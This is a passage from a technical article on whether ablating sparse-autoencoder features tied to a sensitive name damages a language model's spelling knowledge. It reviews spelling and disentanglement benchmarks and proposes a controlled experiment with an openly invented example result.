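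The same model got much worse at some questions about Chinese characters. Its accuracy at picking out a character pronounced the same as another fell from 96.5% to 57.5%, and its accuracy at counting strokes fell from 63.0% to 47.0%. Its MMLU-Pro score did not reflect this decline. Its score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, fell by 4.7 points, so a general test in the affected language may detect a problem, but the C-Eval score would not have shown that the problem was pronunciation.

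### Benchmarks of spelling

The English spelling tasks in that experiment came from CUTE, a benchmark published in 2024. *Byte Language Models* (2026) lists CUTE's main tasks as spelling a word, joining letters back into a word, checking whether a word contains a letter, and inserting, deleting, swapping or substituting characters and words. In *PACUTE*, Montalan, Africa and colleagues (2026) ran CUTE on a wide range of models. The table shows some of their results scored in two ways. Only Gemini had reasoning switched on.

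| Model | Answer matches exactly | Answer appears in the response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.6% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 82.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.3% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.4% | 57.3% |

Gemini's two scores show that the model nearly always had the right answer but often presented it in the wrong format. An exact-match score on such a benchmark is therefore an unreliable sign of damage, because it could drop sharply if an edit made a model wordier, even with no loss of spelling knowledge.

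An overall score also combines tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Before its conversion to bytes, Qwen3.8-27B spelled every test word correctly but inserted letters correctly only 21.2% of the time. An edit could considerably weaken the model's preference for the right letters without changing any answers on the spelling task, and the insertion score had little room to fall.

Letter-counting tests are even less useful on small models. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models gave the same count, usually 1, for most words. A counting test therefore could not show a loss of spelling knowledge in Gemma 2, which is a natural choice for an experiment on removing names because it has public SAEs.

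Benchmark designers also tend to throw away the questions that would be most useful for detecting lost spelling. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests what models know about the foundations of reading, including phonics and spelling rules, and the best models scored above 90% in English. The designers started with 377 English questions and dropped 217 because all ten trial models answered them correctly. Dropping them makes sense for ranking models, but questions that every intact model gets right are ideal for detecting damage. The remaining questions concern the rules of a language, which removing one name should hardly affect.

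A loss that affected only one letter would barely change the score on even a good spelling benchmark. If one test word in ten starts with S and an edit makes the model misspell 5% of those words, only two answers would change on a 400-question task like those Zhang and colleagues used. Damage to the spelling of the removed name itself would not show up unless the benchmark included that name.

### RAVEL and single attributes

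*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing for this problem. It measures whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others.

For example, a model reads "Paris is in the continent of". The experimenter takes the part of the activation that is supposed to represent the continent and replaces it with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The same replacement in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The Cause score is the share of cases in which the targeted attribute changes as intended, and the Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is

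$$\text{Disentangle}=\tfrac12\,(\text{Cause}+\text{Iso}).$$

On Llama2-7B, the best method scored 60.1% for entities it had not been trained on. An SAE scored 48.6%, and replacing the whole activation scored 40.5%. Huang and colleagues found some pairs of attributes, such as a city's country and language, hard to separate with every supervised method they tried.

The only people in RAVEL are Nobel laureates, and none of their five attributes involves spelling: field, award year, birth year, country of birth and gender. The dataset does include the pronunciation of verbs, so its format can handle knowledge of a word's form as well as its meaning. Later work has mostly used a narrower part of the dataset. *MIB* (2025) and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) both use only the country, continent and language of cities.

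Adding a laureate's first letter as a sixth attribute would be easy. The experimenter could change the field from physics to literature and check whether the model still gives C as the first letter of "Curie". This would still leave three gaps:

- RAVEL checks the edited entity and no other words, so it would miss damage to "cat" or "Canada".
- Huang and colleagues edited only the last token of each name, while the first letter of a long name belongs to its first token.
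- RAVEL swaps in values from real sentences, which keeps the activations realistic. Negative ablation can push them far outside their normal range, so an edit could do more damage than a good RAVEL score would suggest.

### SAEBench's scores for removal

SAEBench, the set of tests by Karvonen and colleagues that includes the absorption score, has three other scores related to removal. For its unlearning score, it uses an SAE to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology, as Farrell and colleagues did. It tries 16 combinations of settings, made from two limits on how often a latent may fire on ordinary text, two numbers of latents and four strengths. It discards every combination that lowers accuracy on four unrelated MMLU subjects to 99% or less, counting only questions that the model reliably answered correctly before the edit. The score is the lowest accuracy on hazardous biology among the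 remaining combinations.

This procedure selects the setting that makes the model forget the most without harming its performance on those four subjects, even if that setting also ruins the model's spelling.

Another score, Targeted Probe Perturbation, measures whether removing one category affects others. Karvonen and colleagues train a probe for each of several professions or types of product, then set the latents most relevant to one category to zero. With $A_j$ as the accuracy of probe $j$ before the ablation and $A_{i,j}$ as its accuracy after ablating the latents for category $i$, the score compares the loss for the target with the loss for the rest:

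$$\text{TPP}=\underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j-A_{i,j})-\underset{i\neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j-A_{i,j}).$$

An experimenter could replace the professions with names and add 26 first-letter probes. Averaging the probes' scores could hide damage to a single letter, because a 50-point fall in one probe would lower the average by less than 2 points. The probes also read the activations without running the rest of the model, so they cannot show whether later layers restore the letter.

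The third score, Spurious Correlation Removal, starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, so its predictions mix up profession and gender. Karvonen and colleagues ablate the gender latents and measure how much the classifier's accuracy at identifying professions improves on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses. This test can't be applied to a name and its first letter, because a balanced set would need examples of "Snowden" that don't start with S.

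### The missing study

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have removed the feature for a sensitive name and then tested spelling. The closest experiment, in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), ablated SAE features for particular names in GPT-2. The model had to finish sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the right answer was the recipient's name. Ablating one feature lowered the model's preference for the corresponding name by 0.67 logits on average and had almost no effect on other names.

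Ablating 15 features at once lowered the model's average preference for the correct name from 3.71 to 3.33, but the model still chose correctly 98% of the time. Choosing between two names in the prompt does not require knowing how to spell either, so this result doesn't show whether ablation damages spelling. Tests should record the strength of the model's preference as well as its accuracy, because the preference can weaken while accuracy stays high.

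### A direct test

All the pieces of a direct test already exist. An experimenter would need an open model with public SAEs and a list of sensitive names, each paired with an ordinary name, such as a politician with an equally famous athlete. The two names in a pair should match in three respects:

- **Frequency in training text.** Models know common names better, which could make them either easier or harder to damage.
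- **Number of tokens.** When Larni and colleagues asked models for the length of a word without letting them reason first, accuracy fell from 97.7% for single-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens.
- **First letter.** Absorption differs greatly from letter to letter within the same SAE.

The match can't be perfect. According to *CharBench* (2025), for example, errors in counting letters depend more on how often the letter occurs than on how the word is split. Comparing each name with itself before and after the edit removes most of these differences, and using many pairs should average out the rest.

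The edits also have to cause equal forgetting. Otherwise, a sensitive name might seem to lose more spelling only because its edit was stronger. The experimenter could strengthen each edit until the model has lost 80% of the facts it could recall about that person. The experimenter could also report the strength of each edit, since some names may need a stronger one to reach 80%.

The next step is to choose four groups of test words. For George Bush, they would be the surname, strings that share its token, such as "Shepherd's Bush", other words that start with B, and words that start with a different letter. There should be enough words to choose from, since the spelling dataset that Hiraoka and Inui built for LLaMA3-8B contains 19,724 tokens. Half of the words in each group should start with a capital, because a name's latent may have absorbed a feature for capital letters only.

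A spelling test should cover each word's first letter, last letter, full spelling and length, because testing the first letter alone would be too narrow. When Deng and colleagues ablated the latents for the first-letter task on the word "break", the model still ranked K, E and A highly. An answer of K would suggest that the model could no longer identify which letter comes first but still represented some of the letters in the word.

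The wording of the prompts can also affect the results. Acharya and colleagues found that larger models tended to continue an unfinished sentence instead of answering it unless the prompt included a few solved examples. Changing the opening from "The word" to "In the word" shifted the accuracy of their probes by 2 to 5 percentage points, so the prompts must be identical before and after the edit. The experimenter should also ask the model to copy the name, and to spell an unrelated word in a prompt that mentions the name. If the model also fails these tasks, the edit may have disrupted its response to any prompt containing the name.

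A control edit would show how much damage comes from disturbing the model at all. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) uses such a control, running each sentence without ablation, with the chosen features ablated, and with an equal number of random features ablated. For a name, ablating a random latent would often do nothing, because most latents are inactive on any given token. A fairer control would change the activation wherever the name's latent fires, by the same amount as the original edit but along a random latent's direction. In Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with a letter's direction, compared with 0.12 for the "short" latent.

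### An invented result

Suppose that the experimenter removes a name starting with S and tests 400 other words that start with S. The numbers below are invented.

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before the edit** | 354 | 26 |
| **Wrong before the edit** | 6 | 14 |

Accuracy falls from 380 words to 360, or from 95% to 90%. McNemar's test, which Larni and colleagues use to compare models, considers only the words whose result changed. If the edit had no consistent effect, about as many words should improve as get worse. With $b$ newly misspelled words and $c$ newly correct ones, the statistic is

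$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(26-6)^2}{26+6}=12.5.$$

Chance alone would produce a value this high about once in 2,500 tests. A common correction for small samples lowers the value to 11.3, which chance would still produce only about once in 1,300 tests.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many tests the experimenter ran. Three groups of words and four questions make 12 tests for one name, and the result would easily remain significant after correcting for that number. With 40 names there would be 480 tests, and the same result would no longer be significant under the strictest correction. The calculation also treats the words as independent. If "surveil", "surveillance" and "surveyor" all fail together, they are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

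The removed name can't be tested this way because it is only one word. Evidence that its spelling was lost has to come from comparing, across many names, how much the model's preference for the right letter drops.

### What the four groups would reveal

Different causes should leave different patterns. The table shows what to expect if the edit sets the name's latent to zero.

| Cause | The name | Strings sharing its token | Other words with the same first letter | Words with different letters |
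|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Loses its first letter | Affected only where the latent fires | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Damage to a shared token | Loses several letters | Lose several letters | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Damage to a general letter feature | Loses its first letter | Lose that letter | Lose their first letter | Unaffected |
| General damage | Gets worse | Get worse | Get worse | Get worse |

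The invented result fits the third row if accuracy held steady on words with different letters, and the fourth row if it fell by about 5 points on those words too. A similar loss after the random control edit would also suggest general damage. Absorption alone would not explain the result after zeroing, but it could explain it after steering or projection, because those edits also affect other words.

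The first two rows can be hard to tell apart when a surname is a single token. Repeating the edit without the letter component of the latent's direction would help distinguish them. If the model then loses the same facts but still gives the correct first letter, the letter component caused the earlier first-letter errors.

Removing features tied to an athlete's name could produce all of these patterns, so none of them would show that political or legal sensitivity matters. To show that, the model would have to lose more spelling knowledge for sensitive names than for the ordinary names paired with them, after forgetting both equally. If sensitivity made no difference, the sensitive name should do worse in about half of the pairs. With 20 pairs, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

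A stronger test would use the same name in two models. Alibaba's Qwen models restrict some political topics that Meta's Llama models discuss freely, so an experimenter could remove the features tied to "Xi Jinping" and to a matched ordinary name from both. If only Qwen lost more spelling knowledge for "Xi Jinping" than for the ordinary name, the likely cause would be how it was trained to treat Xi's name. A similar difference in both models would suggest that the cause was a property of the name itself, such as its tokens or how often it appears in training data.
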